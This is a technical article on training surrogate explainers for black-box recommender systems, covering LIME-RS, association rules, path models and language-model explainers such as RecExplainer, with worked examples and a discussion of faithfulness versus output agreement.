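# Training a separate model to explain a black-box recommender, and testing whether it tracks how the recommender works

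## What a recommender computes and what a faithful explanation of it would be

A recommender system picks the few items from a large catalogue, such as films, shoes or news stories, that a particular person is likely to want. Shops, streaming services and social networks use these systems, and most of them learn from past behaviour. The company records what each user clicked, bought or watched, and uses those records to train a model that scores every item for every user. The system then shows each user the highest-scoring items. The model computes the scores from long vectors of numbers that were adjusted during training. It is a black box in the sense that nobody can look at those vectors and say why one item scored higher than another.

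One response is to train a second model, the explainer *g*, to explain the deployed recommender *f*. The explainer learns from the outputs of *f*, or from the vectors inside it, and produces something a person can read, such as a list of weighted features, a few past purchases or a paragraph of prose. An explainer is called a surrogate if it also makes the predictions itself, so that the reasons for its predictions can stand in for the reasons for the recommender's. But *g* is still a different model. It may predict the outputs of *f* very well but compute them differently, in which case its explanation doesn't show how *f* works. Understanding how this can happen requires knowing roughly what *f* computes.

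### From a history to a score

*RecExplainer* (Lei, Lian and colleagues, 2023), which trains a language model as the explainer, uses the usual setup. A user *u* is represented by the items they interacted with, in order, written $x_u = \langle a_1, a_2, \ldots \rangle$. The recommender $f$ takes this history and a candidate item and returns a number. Training pushes $f(x_u, a_i)$ above $f(x_u, a_j)$ whenever the user favoured item $a_i$ over item $a_j$. The numbers have no unit, and only their order matters for the final list.

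The classic way to produce such a number is matrix factorisation. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, reported that the Netflix Prize, a public contest in predicting film ratings, had shown it to beat the older nearest-neighbour techniques, which work from similarities between users or between items. Each user gets a vector $p_u$ and each item a vector $q_i$, both with *K* entries, and the score is their inner product, which *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2017) writes as

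$$\hat{y}_{ui} = p_u^{\top} q_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{uk}\, q_{ik}.$$

Suppose *K* is 2 and a user has the vector (1.2, 0.5). Item 4071 has the vector (1.0, 0.4) and scores 1.2 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.4. Item 88, with the vector (0.2, 1.0), scores 0.74, and item 950, with the vector (−0.5, 0.6), scores −0.3. The user sees item 4071 first. Real systems use vectors with dozens or hundreds of entries, none of them labeled.

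In plain matrix factorisation the user's vector is a stored parameter, fitted during training. The history shaped it, but the history is no longer an input at the moment of recommendation, so one cannot delete a purchase and watch the score move without fitting the vector again. The two-tower design differs on exactly this point. One network (a "tower") computes the user vector from the history or profile, a second network computes the item vector from whatever describes the item, and the score is again a similarity between the two:

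$$z_u = f_{\theta_u}(x_u), \qquad z_i = f_{\theta_i}(x_i), \qquad s(u,i) = z_u^{\top} z_i.$$

These vectors are the recommender's embeddings. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) attributes the design's popularity to its separate towers, which let a company compute all its item vectors in advance and store them in an index. At request time, the company computes one user vector and searches the index for the nearest items. Some systems, such as *BACH* (2026), first scale both vectors to length one, so that their inner product equals the cosine of the angle between them.

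Engineers have also tried replacing the inner product with a small neural network that learns how to measure similarity. *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020) found that a carefully configured inner product largely outperformed the learned version. Searching with an inner product also requires much less computation. So in many recommenders the last step is simple arithmetic, and the vectors that go into it are the part that is hard to interpret. A sequential model such as SASRec adds self-attention, which weighs the items in a history against one another, so that their order and the dependencies between distant purchases affect the score.

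The recommendations a user sees may depend on more than this one model. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual industrial pipeline, in which a two-tower model fetches candidates and a heavier model re-ranks them. An explainer trained on the first stage explains why an item became a candidate, but not why it ranked first.

Many recommenders never receive a title, a genre or a description. In their survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) note that most traditional methods represent users and items as unique IDs and learn everything else from patterns of interaction. Such a model might receive a Swedish detective series only as item 4071. The vector it learns for the series can still reflect genre, because people who watch one detective series tend to watch others, and training moves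 items with overlapping audiences close together. But the word "detective" appears nowhere in the computation. When an explainer writes that a user enjoys gloomy Nordic crime, it is at best translating a pattern in the vectors into words, and someone has to check that the translation is accurate.

*Suggest, Complement, Inspire* (2025) describes one exception, a two-tower model at Allegro, an online marketplace. Products there come and go so fast that learning a separate vector for each ID works badly, so the model takes a product's title, price and category as input. The explanation "similar price, same category" could be literally true for a recommender of this kind.

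### Training one model to copy another

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, instead of on the original labels. Here the teacher is *f*, the student is *g*, and the original label would be the item the user bought next. The student is trained to reproduce *f*'s predictions, including the mistakes, so it would be a worse copy of *f* if it predicted purchases more accurately than *f* does.

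To compare two models item by item, one first turns scores into probabilities. The standard device is the softmax,

$$p(i \mid u) = \frac{\exp(s(u,i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(s(u,j)/\tau)},$$

where the sum runs over the catalogue and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the probability concentrates on the top items. With τ = 1 the three scores from the example, 1.4, 0.74 and −0.3, become probabilities of about 0.59, 0.30 and 0.11. With τ = 0.5 the share of the first item rises to 0.77. The usual distillation loss is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher's distribution to the student's, averaged over users:

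$$\mathrm{KL}(p_f \,\|\, p_g) = \sum_{i} p_f(i \mid u)\, \log \frac{p_f(i \mid u)}{p_g(i \mid u)}.$$

The loss is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Because the teacher's probability multiplies each term, errors on items that the teacher ranks highly count the most. A student that assigns 0.50, 0.39 and 0.11 to the three items has the right order but is slightly underconfident, and its loss is about 0.02. A student that swaps the first two items, with 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11, has a loss of about 0.20. On a real catalogue, the sum in the softmax runs over millions of items. *BACH* trains an ordinary recommender with the same sum and replaces the full catalogue with a small set of sampled candidates. Distillation can do the same.

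Every quantity in this loss is an output, so no term represents the purchases that moved the score or anything else that happened inside *f* to produce it.

### How much of the recommender is open to inspection

What an explainer can learn depends on how much of *f* its builders can access. With the least access, they see only ranked lists, such as the ten items on the screen in order. They can train *g* to reproduce that order, but the lists don't show how close the items' scores were.

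Scores show the margins between items, which the list alone does not. With the scores, one can compute the KL loss above and measure how far a recommended item's score falls when the user's history changes, even if the fall is too small to alter the list.

The next level is access to embeddings. In a two-tower model that scores items by inner product, anyone with both sets of vectors can recompute the scores, so this level includes the previous one. It also allows a different kind of explainer, which takes the recommender's own vectors as input and learns to describe their content in words. But you cannot tell from the embeddings alone how the user tower computed a user's vector from that user's history.

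Computing gradients generally requires the weights and code of *f*. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes as an input changes. An item ID can't be changed by a small amount, so the gradient is taken with respect to the vector that represents each item in the history.

Familiar explanation methods sit at different points on this scale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, lists several families for language models. Perturbation methods delete or replace parts of the input and record how the output changes. Local surrogates fit a simple model to the large model's behaviour around a single case. Both can work from outputs alone, while gradient methods need access to the model's internals.

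The scale leaves out whether a researcher can submit invented histories. A researcher with a fixed log of scores can see which purchases tend to go with which recommendations. A researcher who sees only ranked lists, but can submit any history, can change one purchase at a time and may well learn more about what the recommendations depend on.

### Agreement, faithfulness and plausibility

A customer has bought a tent, a sleeping bag and a phone charger, and the shop's recommender suggests a camping stove. The recommender represents these products only as IDs. The charger and the stove were in the same spring promotion, thousands of people bought both, and nearly all of the stove's score comes from the charger. An explainer trained on the recommender's outputs also ranks the stove first, but its explanation is that the customer seems to be planning a camping trip.

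Output agreement is how often, or how closely, the explainer's outputs match the recommender's, and for this customer it is perfect. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, and the sentence about camping is very convincing. Faithfulness is how far an explanation names what actually produced the recommendation. The sentence about camping is unfaithful, because the recommender still offers the stove without the tent and sleeping bag in the history, but not without the charger. Removal tests, which delete the interactions that an explanation names, build on this idea. An explanation that named the charger would be faithful, but most customers would find it baffling.

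Sun distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility in much the same way, and adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals. Sun warns in the thesis that a readable and persuasive explanation may not match the model's decision process, and can then give users unjustified confidence or hide a fault. Sun also treats all explanations as simplifications, which makes faithfulness a matter of degree.

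For a recommender that works from IDs, the faithful explanation that is easiest to support is one about the user's history, such as that the score depended on certain purchases and would have been lower without them. An explanation about the user's tastes is harder to support, because it requires showing both that the user vector encodes the taste and that the score depends on that part of the vector.

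Some papers use "fidelity" to mean output agreement, and others use it to mean faithfulness. The two uses can appear close together. Lei and colleagues require a surrogate to keep fidelity to the original model, which in context means matching its predictions, and their abstract then promises "high-fidelity" explanations. It therefore helps to check how a fidelity score was calculated. If the calculation compared only the outputs of two models, the score measures output agreement, however the paper describes it.

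"Interpretable" can describe a model's workings or only the text it writes. A white-box explainer is a model whose workings a person can read, such as a linear formula with a handful of weights or a small decision tree. If a large weight on the tent leads the formula to predict the stove, then the tent is the reason for the formula's prediction, and the only remaining question is whether it was also the reason for the recommender's. A language model can write a clear paragraph, but the model itself is a black box with far more parameters than most recommenders, and the paragraph might not describe how the model reached its own prediction. Lei and colleagues argue that simplicity usually makes surrogates less faithful, and that language models may remove the need for self-explaining surrogates to be simple. Language models may well match the recommender more closely and write better explanations.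 But surrogates were kept simple so that people could inspect them, and fluent text does not let people inspect a language model.

### Who wants an explanation

Users mostly want help with a decision, such as whether a film is worth two hours or how to stop a shop from showing them prams. Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein (2025), in *Toward Operationalizing a Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems Explanations*, list transparency, better-informed decisions, trust and satisfaction among the usual aims of explanations. Plausibility matters a lot to users, who have almost no way to check whether an explanation is faithful. Wardatzky and colleagues, who read 1,012 papers for a survey, observe that work on new explanation methods mainly evaluates how the method generates its raw output, while user studies often show simulated explanations that no explainer produced. As a result,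 people seldom rate explanations whose origin anyone has examined.

Developers want explanations that help them find bugs and biases and improve the model. A plausible but unfaithful explanation misleads them. In the camping example, it would hide the promotion effect, which an engineer would want to fix.

Auditors and regulators need claims they can trust even when the company stands to gain from a particular answer. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (adopted text, Council of the EU) requires online platforms to state in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommenders and any options users have to change them. Platforms must explain why they suggest certain information, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

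That duty is to describe the system in general, so a platform can meet it without giving a reason for any single recommendation. The description must still be true of *f*, and a list of criteria taken from an unfaithful explainer would misinform the public even if its language were plain and intelligible. Article 40 goes further for very large platforms, letting regulators demand an explanation of a recommender's design, logic, functioning and testing.

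Regulators can ask quite specific questions. In November 2026 the European Commission, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, objected to a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, such as sadness or body image, the more of it the feed recommends. An explainer could help to settle whether this happens only if it faithfully described how the recommendations depend on the user's history.

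## Readable models fitted to the recommender's scores

Researchers can describe how recommendations depend on a user's history by fitting a second model that is small enough to read. This model might be a linear formula over film genres, a list of rules linking past purchases to new ones, or a graph of weighted paths from a user to a film.

### A linear formula around one recommendation

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction at a time. Its premise is that a complicated model may behave simply within a small region, as a short stretch of a curve looks nearly straight. LIME varies the input, scores each variation with the black box, and fits a linear formula to those scores. Nóbrega and Marinho adapted the method to recommenders in 2019 under the name LIME-RS.

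The starting point is a pair $x = (u, i)$, the user and the recommended item. LIME-RS draws a sample of other pairs $x'$ from the data, in its main mode by keeping the user and swapping the item, and asks the recommender *f* for the score of each. It also describes each item in readable terms, for example as a row $z'$ of zeros and ones that records a film's genres. The explainer *g* is a linear formula over these genres, $g(z') = w_0 + w^{\top} z'$. Its weights minimise a loss that Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2021), in *Adherence and Constancy in LIME-RS Explanations for Recommendation*, set out in essentially this form:

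$$\sum_{x'} \pi_x(x')\,\bigl(f(x') - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,x')^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The squared term is the gap between the recommender's score and the formula's. The factor $\pi_x$ makes sampled pairs count for less the further they are from the original pair. *D* measures that distance, and σ sets how quickly the influence fades. A pair at distance σ counts about 0.37 times as much as one at distance zero, and a pair at twice that distance counts about 0.02 times as much. The last term, Ω, penalises formulas that use many genres. If science fiction ends up with the largest weight, the explanation is that the recommender suggested the film because it is science fiction.

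The original LIME creates samples by switching features on and off. Doing this to *The Matrix* might produce a version labelled as a Western, and a recommender that identifies films only by ID can't score that invented film. LIME-RS avoids this problem by using only real users and real films. But it can't test small changes to a film, because the nearest available sample is a different film with a different audience, and the recommender may treat even two films with the same genres very differently.

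LIME-RS also draws popular items more often than obscure ones, which can change the explanation even when the recommender stays the same. Suppose a recommender ignores genre and scores 10 hit films at 0.9 and the other 90 films in the catalogue at 0.3. Eight of the hits are action films, and so are 30 of the others. If the formula contains only the action genre, and we leave out the distance weights, the fitted weight equals the average score of the action films minus the average score of the rest. A uniform sample gives 0.43 − 0.32 = 0.11. If each hit is 50 times as likely to be drawn as each other film, the result is 0.86 − 0.68 = 0.18. The weight is positive in both cases because action films are more common among the hits, and it is larger when the sample favours hits.

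The sampling rule is one of several settings to choose. *On the Bias-Variance Characteristics of LIME and SHAP* (2022), a study of movie recommendation, also lists the definition of the neighbourhood and the type of simple model, and states that such choices heavily influence the explanation. It found that LIME does worse where data are sparse, but comparatively well where they are dense against SHAP, another method that assigns each feature a share of a prediction. The sparse regions matter a great deal because most users of a real service have interacted with only a tiny fraction of its catalogue.

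### Repeated runs and known answers

LIME-RS samples at random, so two runs on the same recommendation can give different explanations. To measure how often this happens, Anelli and colleagues ran LIME-RS on each user's top recommendation with ten different random seeds and sorted the genres in each explanation by weight. They tested two recommenders that use information about the films' content. Att-Item-kNN compares neighbours by their attributes, and VSM (Vector Space Model) places users and items in a common space of content features. The data came from MovieLens 1M, MovieLens Small and Yahoo! Movies.

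Their first measure, constancy, is calculated for each position in the sorted list. It is the share of the ten runs that have the most common genre for that position, averaged over users. It equals 1 if each user's genre there is the same in every run, and it can't fall below 0.1. The second measure, adherence, is the share of explanations whose first *k* genres include none of the film's actual genres, so a lower number is better despite the name.

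| Recommender and data | Constancy, 1st genre | Constancy, 3rd genre | Constancy, 5th genre | First genre wrong | First three all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att-Item-kNN, MovieLens 1M | 0.913 | 0.693 | 0.573 | 27.7% | 4.9% |
| Att-Item-kNN, MovieLens Small | 0.883 | 0.664 | 0.562 | 23.6% | 1.8% |
| Att-Item-kNN, Yahoo! Movies | 0.923 | 0.723 | 0.583 | 36.0% | 4.8% |
| VSM, MovieLens 1M | 0.893 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 53.6% | 10.9% |
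| VSM, MovieLens Small | 0.946 | 0.834 | 0.805 | 43.8% | 4.0% |
| VSM, Yahoo! Movies | 0.973 | 0.889 | 0.906 | 10.1% | 0.2% |

The leading genre is fairly stable, but for Att-Item-kNN the lower positions change a lot. Some of that is probably harmless, since two genres with nearly equal weights can swap places and count as a disagreement at both positions. Leading with a genre the film doesn't belong to is a more serious problem. This happens more than half the time with VSM on MovieLens 1M, even though the ten runs mostly agree on the leading genre. A genre the film lacks has the value 0 in the linear formula and adds nothing to the film's score, so an explanation that leads with it doesn't explain even the explainer's own prediction.

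A correct genre is much weaker evidence, because adherence compares the explanation with the film's description, not with the recommender. "Because it is science fiction" passes for any science fiction film, even one that *f* recommended only for its popularity. Anelli and colleagues suspect that popularity interferes with LIME-RS in these datasets. Recommending the most popular films beat both recommenders by a wide margin. On Yahoo! Movies it reached 0.219 on nDCG, a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.022 for Att-Item-kNN and 0.013 for VSM. But they used the popularity-based sampling throughout, so their experiment can't show how much of the problem the sampling caused. The two recommenders were also so weak that the results may not carry over to better ones.

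LIME-RS is also less accurate for top-ranked items, which are the ones users see. In *Towards Local Post-hoc Recommender Systems Explanations*, Chanson, Labroche and Verdeaux applied it to a matrix-factorisation recommender on MovieLens ratings, with 1,000 samples per explanation. Its formula missed the recommender's predicted rating by an average of 0.39 stars for random pairs of users and films, but by 1.59 stars for each user's top film. To explain a top film, LIME-RS swaps in other films, most of which have lower scores, so it has few high-scoring examples to learn from.

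Chanson and colleagues then tested LIME-RS on a recommender whose scoring rule they knew. For each case, they picked ten films the user had rated, gave each a random weight, and used the weighted sum of the user's ratings for those films as the recommender's score. An explainer had to identify those ten films among 9,724. LIME-RS found none of them, while a baseline that guessed among the films the user had rated found about 5%. The main mode of LIME-RS keeps the user fixed and changes only the candidate film. This recommender's score depended only on the user's ratings, so every sample got the same score and the samples contained no information about which films mattered. Chanson and colleagues report that the LIME-RS formula still predicted the scores well, but a constant score is easy to predict.

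One could object that this mode of LIME-RS was bound to fail on the recommender built for the test. In a second test, the recommender used one known formula for cases close to the original and another for everything else, and LIME-RS was switched to a mode that samples users as well as films. It found 3.6% of the films in the nearby formula, compared with 6.8% for guessing.

Their own method, LIRE, creates artificial users. Its most successful version adds small random changes to the real user's ratings, uses least squares to find the user vector that best reproduces the altered ratings, and has the recommender score the film for that artificial user. The least-squares step requires the recommender's item vectors, which is more access than LIME-RS needs, and it raised the average time per explanation from about 1.6 seconds to 27. In the test with ten known films, LIRE found only 21% of them,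 though that was much better than guessing.

### Rules mined from recommendations

Association rules need only a record of which items occur together, so unlike a linear formula over genres, they suit recommenders that work from item IDs alone. In 2018 Peake and Wang used them to explain a matrix-factorisation model, and the survey *Explainable Recommendation* (2018) describes the procedure. For each user, Peake and Wang combine the items in the user's history with the items the model recommends into one "transaction". They then search all users' transactions for rules of the form *X* ⇒ *Y*. If a user has watched *X* and the model recommends *Y*, the explanation reads "Because you watched *X*, we recommend *Y*".

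Three standard statistics measure how strong a rule is. Suppose that of a shop's 1,000 transactions, 200 include the tent, 300 include the stove, and 150 include both. The rule from tent to stove has a support of 150/1,000 = 0.15, the share of all transactions that include both items. Its confidence is 150/200 = 0.75, the share of tent transactions that also include the stove. Its lift is 0.75/0.30 = 2.5, so the stove is 2.5 times as common among tent transactions as among all transactions.

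To explain one user's recommendations, Coba, Confalonieri and Zanker (2022), in *recoXplainer*, a software library that includes a version of the method, keep only the rules whose *X* is in the user's history and whose *Y* is new to the user. They rank these rules by one of the three statistics and keep the *Y* items of the top *D*. The method then gets a score called model fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{|\,\text{recommended items} \cap \text{items predicted by the rules}\,|}{|\,\text{recommended items}\,|}.$$

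This score is a form of output agreement because it counts how many of the recommendations the rules could also have made. Coba and colleagues found that it is low when the rules are limited to a few predictions per user and rises as they make more. But more predictions require more rules, so longer lists of rules tend to score higher even though they are harder to read.

A matching rule can easily name the wrong cause. In the earlier camping example, the stove's score came from the phone charger, and removing the tent would not have changed it. Ranking by confidence still puts the tent first if tent owners are more likely to have the stove than charger owners are. The method never removes the tent from a history and reruns the recommender to check. Each transaction also contains the user's real purchases, so two products can form a strong rule just because many people bought both, whatever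 the recommender does.

The rules may also fail to explain most recommendations. Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Post-Hoc Causal Explanations for Recommendation*, applied them to three sequential recommenders, on a small MovieLens dataset and on Amazon purchases of office products. The rules could explain only about 7% to 14% of the recommendations. Coverage was highest for FPMC, which directly learns which item tends to follow which, and lower for the two neural networks, so coverage depends a good deal on the recommender. The test was demanding because each history had only five items and each user got a single recommendation. A user with hundreds of purchases would match more rules.

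A rule gives the same explanation for everyone it applies to. Xu and colleagues describe two people to whom one of the neural networks recommended *Pulp Fiction*. In both cases, the explanation from the rules was that the person had seen *The Sound of Music*, regardless of what else was in their history.

Xu and colleagues' alternative is to learn rules for one user at a time by changing that user's history. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns what typical histories look like and can generate variations on a given one. It produces 500 altered versions of the user's history, replacing some items and keeping the length the same, and the recommender gives its top item *Y* for each. A logistic regression then estimates how strongly each past item $H_j$ leads to each recommendation:

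$$P(Y \mid H_1, \ldots, H_n) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} \theta_{H_j, Y}\, \gamma^{\,n-j}\right).$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, θ is the strength of the link from one item to another, and γ, set to 0.7, reduces the influence of older items. The explanation is the item with the strongest link to the actual recommendation, provided it appears in the user's real history. With the strictest setting, this method explained 95% to 99% of recommendations.

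Because the method alters the history, it is a more credible guide than co-occurrence mining to what the recommender depends on. Xu and colleagues checked whether the recommendation was more frequent when the named item was present than when it was absent. At the same setting, this held for 92% to 99% of the explanations. The check is weaker than these figures suggest because it reuses the altered histories that produced the explanations and counts any increase, however small. Xu and colleagues point out that with only one altered history, coverage and the share of verified explanations would both be 100% despite almost no evidence.

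For some purposes it may not matter that rules don't describe how the recommender works. The survey *Explainable Recommendation* argues that a statement such as "70% of your friends bought this item" isn't fake if the statistic is true, even if the recommender never used it. Shmaryahu, Shani and Shapira openly take this approach. They run a set of simple, easily explained recommenders beside the complex one, and when a simple one agrees on an item, they show its explanation as a reason why the item may suit the user. That can help a customer decide whether to buy the item, but it doesn't show a developer or an auditor why the complex recommender chose it. Nor can such a method support the causal claim in "because you watched *X*".

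### Weighted paths from user to item

Association rules link items directly, while a path model follows connections through a graph of users, items and attributes. The path model can therefore also give reasons such as a shared director. In *Distilling Structured Knowledge into Embeddings for Explainable and Accurate Recommendation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained such a model together with an embedding-based recommender.

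The method uses a few chosen types of path through a graph. "User, item, user, item" leads from a person to the films they watched, then to others who watched those films, and then to the films those others watched. "User, item, director, item" leads to other films by the same directors. Each link in the graph has a non-negative weight that is adjusted in training. The strength of a route is the product of the weights along it, and an item's strength for a given path type is the sum of the strengths of all routes of that type that reach it.

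Suppose Ana has watched only film A, Ben has watched A and C, and Cleo has watched A, C and D. Two routes lead from Ana to C, through Ben and through Cleo, and one leads to D, through Cleo. If every link has weight 1, C gets two thirds of the total strength and D one third, leaving out A because Ana has already seen it. If training raises the weight of the link between Cleo and D to 3, C has strength 2 and D has strength 3, so D moves ahead. Someone reading the model can trace the change to that link.

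If $\Pi_P[u,i]$ is the summed strength of the routes of type *P* from user *u* to item *i*, the path model's probability for the item is

$$p_g(i \mid u) = \sum_{P} c_P\, \frac{\Pi_P[u,i]}{Z_{u,P}},$$

where $Z_{u,P}$ scales the strengths for each path type so that they sum to one over all items, and $c_P$ is the learned importance of the path type. The recommender has its own distribution, $p_f$, which it computes from user and item vectors through a softmax. Training minimises a loss with three parts:

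$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_1 + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_2 + \mathcal{L}_3,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\sum_{u,i} \tilde{x}_{ui} \log p_f(i \mid u), \quad \mathcal{L}_2 = -\sum_{u,i} \tilde{x}_{ui} \log p_g(i \mid u), \quad \mathcal{L}_3 = \sum_u \mathrm{KL}(p_g \,\|\, p_f).$$

The vector $\tilde{x}_u$ records what the user clicked, scaled to sum to one. $\mathcal{L}_1$ trains the recommender to predict the clicks, and $\mathcal{L}_2$ trains the path model to do the same. $\mathcal{L}_3$ penalises disagreement between the two models, and training changes both to reduce it, so each learns to imitate the other. Zhang and colleagues begin with large values of α and β, so that both models first learn from the clicks, and later lower them so that the models learn mainly from each other.

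The KL term puts the explainer's distribution first, the reverse of the usual distillation loss. If the path model gives zero probability to an item that no path reaches but the recommender favours, the usual order makes the loss infinite, while this one gives a finite penalty. The KL term can therefore be low even when the paths can't account for some recommendations.

After training, the contribution of a path type *P* to a recommendation is its share of the total:

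$$w_P(u,i) = \frac{c_P\, \Pi_P[u,i]}{\sum_{P'} c_{P'}\, \Pi_{P'}[u,i]}.$$

These are shares of the path model's actual prediction only if the strengths are the scaled ones, already divided by $Z_{u,P}$. A search then finds the strongest individual routes, which supply the details. For one film recommended to a user of Douban, a Chinese social network, the director path contributed 0.62 because the user had already watched a film by the same director. For another of this user's recommendations, the path through other viewers contributed 0.58 and membership of user groups contributed 0.23.

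These numbers describe the path model exactly, but the recommender computes its scores from vectors, not paths. Training links the two models only through their outputs.

### When the recommender moves towards its explainer

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that explainability is hard to assess, and use the KL divergence between the two models as a stand-in for the faithfulness of the explanations. They compared joint training with two other versions. In one, every weight in the path model is fixed at the same value, so only the recommender learns. In the other, the path model first learns from users' clicks, and its weights then stay fixed while the recommender trains towards it. The accuracy figures below are the recommender's nDCG over the top 10 images on Pinterest and the top 100 films on Douban.

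| Version | KL divergence, Pinterest | KL divergence, Douban | Accuracy, Pinterest | Accuracy, Douban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender alone | – | – | 0.0685 | 0.2304 |
| Uniform path weights, never trained | 0.1569 | 0.7426 | 0.0720 | 0.2432 |
| Path model trained first, then fixed | 0.3513 | 0.8101 | 0.0765 | 0.2458 |
| Both trained jointly | 0.1447 | 0.1892 | 0.0768 | 0.2590 |

Joint training has the lowest divergence on both datasets, and on Douban it is lower by a factor of four. On Pinterest, though, uniform weights give 0.1569, almost as low as the 0.1447 from joint training. Those weights were fixed, so training brought the two models closer by changing only the recommender. Some of the closeness may have been there from the start, since a walk through other users with similar tastes is itself a reasonable recommender. Zhang and colleagues don't report how far the recommender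 trained alone was from the path model. Either way, an explainer can score well on this measure without being fitted to the model it explains.

The Pinterest figures also show that a better predictor doesn't necessarily match the recommender more closely. Training the path model on clicks raised its accuracy from 0.0596 to 0.0702 but more than doubled its divergence from the recommender. On Douban, the separately trained path model began to overfit within one pass of training and ended up less accurate than the uniform one. Joint training fixed that, raising the path model's accuracy from 0.1822 to 0.2538. Pulling the recommender towards an arbitrary target doesn't fully explain the gain on Douban, because the uniform weights left a divergence of 0.7426.

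Zhang and colleagues have a reasonable case for changing the recommender. Training can produce many recommenders of nearly equal accuracy, and joint training favours solutions where the recommender and the readable model lie close together. If a company can choose between two equally accurate recommenders, it may as well take the one that a readable model can approximate. In their experiments, joint training also improved the recommender's accuracy by about 12% on both Pinterest and Douban, compared with training it alone. The benefit tended to be larger where data were scarcer. On Yelp, a site for business reviews, the improvement was 14.2% with 40% of the data used for training and 10.1% with 80%. The path model adds no computation to the recommender once training is over.

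Joint training helps a company that is still building its recommender, but not someone who has to explain a deployed recommender they can't retrain. It produces a new recommender with different vectors and different recommendations, and a path model that matches the new recommender may match the old one poorly. A developer investigating a complaint about last month's recommendations needs an explanation of the system that made them.

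None of the three versions fits a path model to a fixed recommender, which would mean adjusting only the path model's weights to bring its outputs closer to the recommender's. The version that trains the path model first instead fixes the explainer and adjusts the recommender, so its 0.3513 doesn't estimate how well a path model could match a deployed system. The missing case also undermines a comparison that Zhang and colleagues make with Peake and Wang. Zhang and colleagues conclude that joint training gives better interpretability than training in sequence, but Peake and Wang trained the recommender first and then fitted rules to its outputs, an order the experiment never tried. A direct test would freeze the recommender, fit the path weights to its outputs, and report the divergence next to that of uniform weights on the same recommender. The difference would show how much the path model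 had learned about the recommender's outputs.

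## Language models trained to imitate a recommender and explain it

RecExplainer trains a recommender in the usual way and freezes its weights, unlike the joint training of Zhang and colleagues. Lei and colleagues then fine-tune a large language model, a network that generates text one piece at a time, on what the recommender does. The language model can give any reason it can put into words, while a path model can only give reasons that exist as links in its graph. Before fine-tuning, the language model has also already learned that people who buy tents often want stoves, which helps it write readable explanations whether or not the recommender relies on such associations.

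RecExplainer comes in three versions. In behaviour alignment, the language model learns to reproduce the recommender's choices from the titles in a user's history. In intention alignment, it gets the recommender's embeddings instead of the titles, and in hybrid alignment it gets both.

### Learning the recommender's choices

Behaviour alignment consists of five tasks, each a set of questions with known answers. In the first, next-item retrieval, each question lists the titles in a user's history, and the answer is the title of the item the recommender scores highest. As in other distillation, that item may not be the one the user bought next.

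The second task is ranking. The question adds five items drawn at random from the catalogue, and the answer lists them in the order of the recommender's scores. In the third task, the question names one candidate item, and the answer is yes if the recommender's score is above a threshold $t^+$ and no if it is below a lower threshold $t^-$. Ranking can't teach the model whether an item's score is high or low, because even a list of five poor matches has a top item.

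The fourth task covers the items themselves, because a language model may have no information about a new or obscure product. Given a title, the model must produce details such as tags, a description or related items. The related items are the ones whose embeddings in the recommender are most similar, so this task also passes on a little of what the recommender has learned. The fifth task uses ordinary conversations between people and ChatGPT, unrelated to recommendation, from a public collection called ShareGPT. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of questions can damage a language model's other abilities, which the explainer needs to follow instructions and write a coherent explanation.

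Training minimises the standard loss for language models, counted only over the answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p_g(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}),$$

where *q* is the question and $y_t$ is the *t*-th token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. The first task passes on less information than the KL loss does. If the recommender gives three items probabilities of 0.59, 0.30 and 0.11, the KL loss uses all three numbers, while the retrieval task uses only the title of the first item. The ranking task adds the order of some items, but no task includes the margins between them.

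None of these training tasks involves explaining a recommendation. Lei and colleagues ask the model whether it would recommend an item, and why, only after training. They hypothesize that a language model that matches the recommender's predictions can imitate its "execution logic" and then use its own knowledge and reasoning to explain the predictions. So the model learns to give the recommender's yes or no during training, but explains that answer with abilities it mostly had beforehand.

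### Turning embeddings into tokens

Lei and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour alignment is limited because it tries to infer what happens inside the recommender from outside observations. Intention alignment therefore keeps the questions but replaces the titles in them with the recommender's own vectors, using a single user vector $e_u$ for the whole history and an item vector for each candidate.

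A language model can't take these vectors as they are. It represents each token by a vector of its own, with 4,096 entries in a typical case, while the recommender's vectors had 192 or 256 entries, depending on the dataset. A small projection network converts one into the other:

$$\tilde{e}_u = \mathrm{GELU}(e_u W_1 + b)\, W_2.$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the vector *b*. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Without it, the two matrices would reduce to one and the projection could only be linear. The result $\tilde{e}_u$ occupies one token position in the question. Items have their own projection of the same form, with separate parameters. Lei and colleagues took the idea from vision-language models, in which a language model receives converted image vectors and learns to answer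 questions about the picture.

Intention alignment also adds a sixth task, history reconstruction. The explainer receives the user vector and must list the titles in the user's history or reproduce a short summary of the user's preferences. Lei and colleagues added the task because the others mostly teach how user vectors relate to item vectors, rather than what a user vector itself contains.

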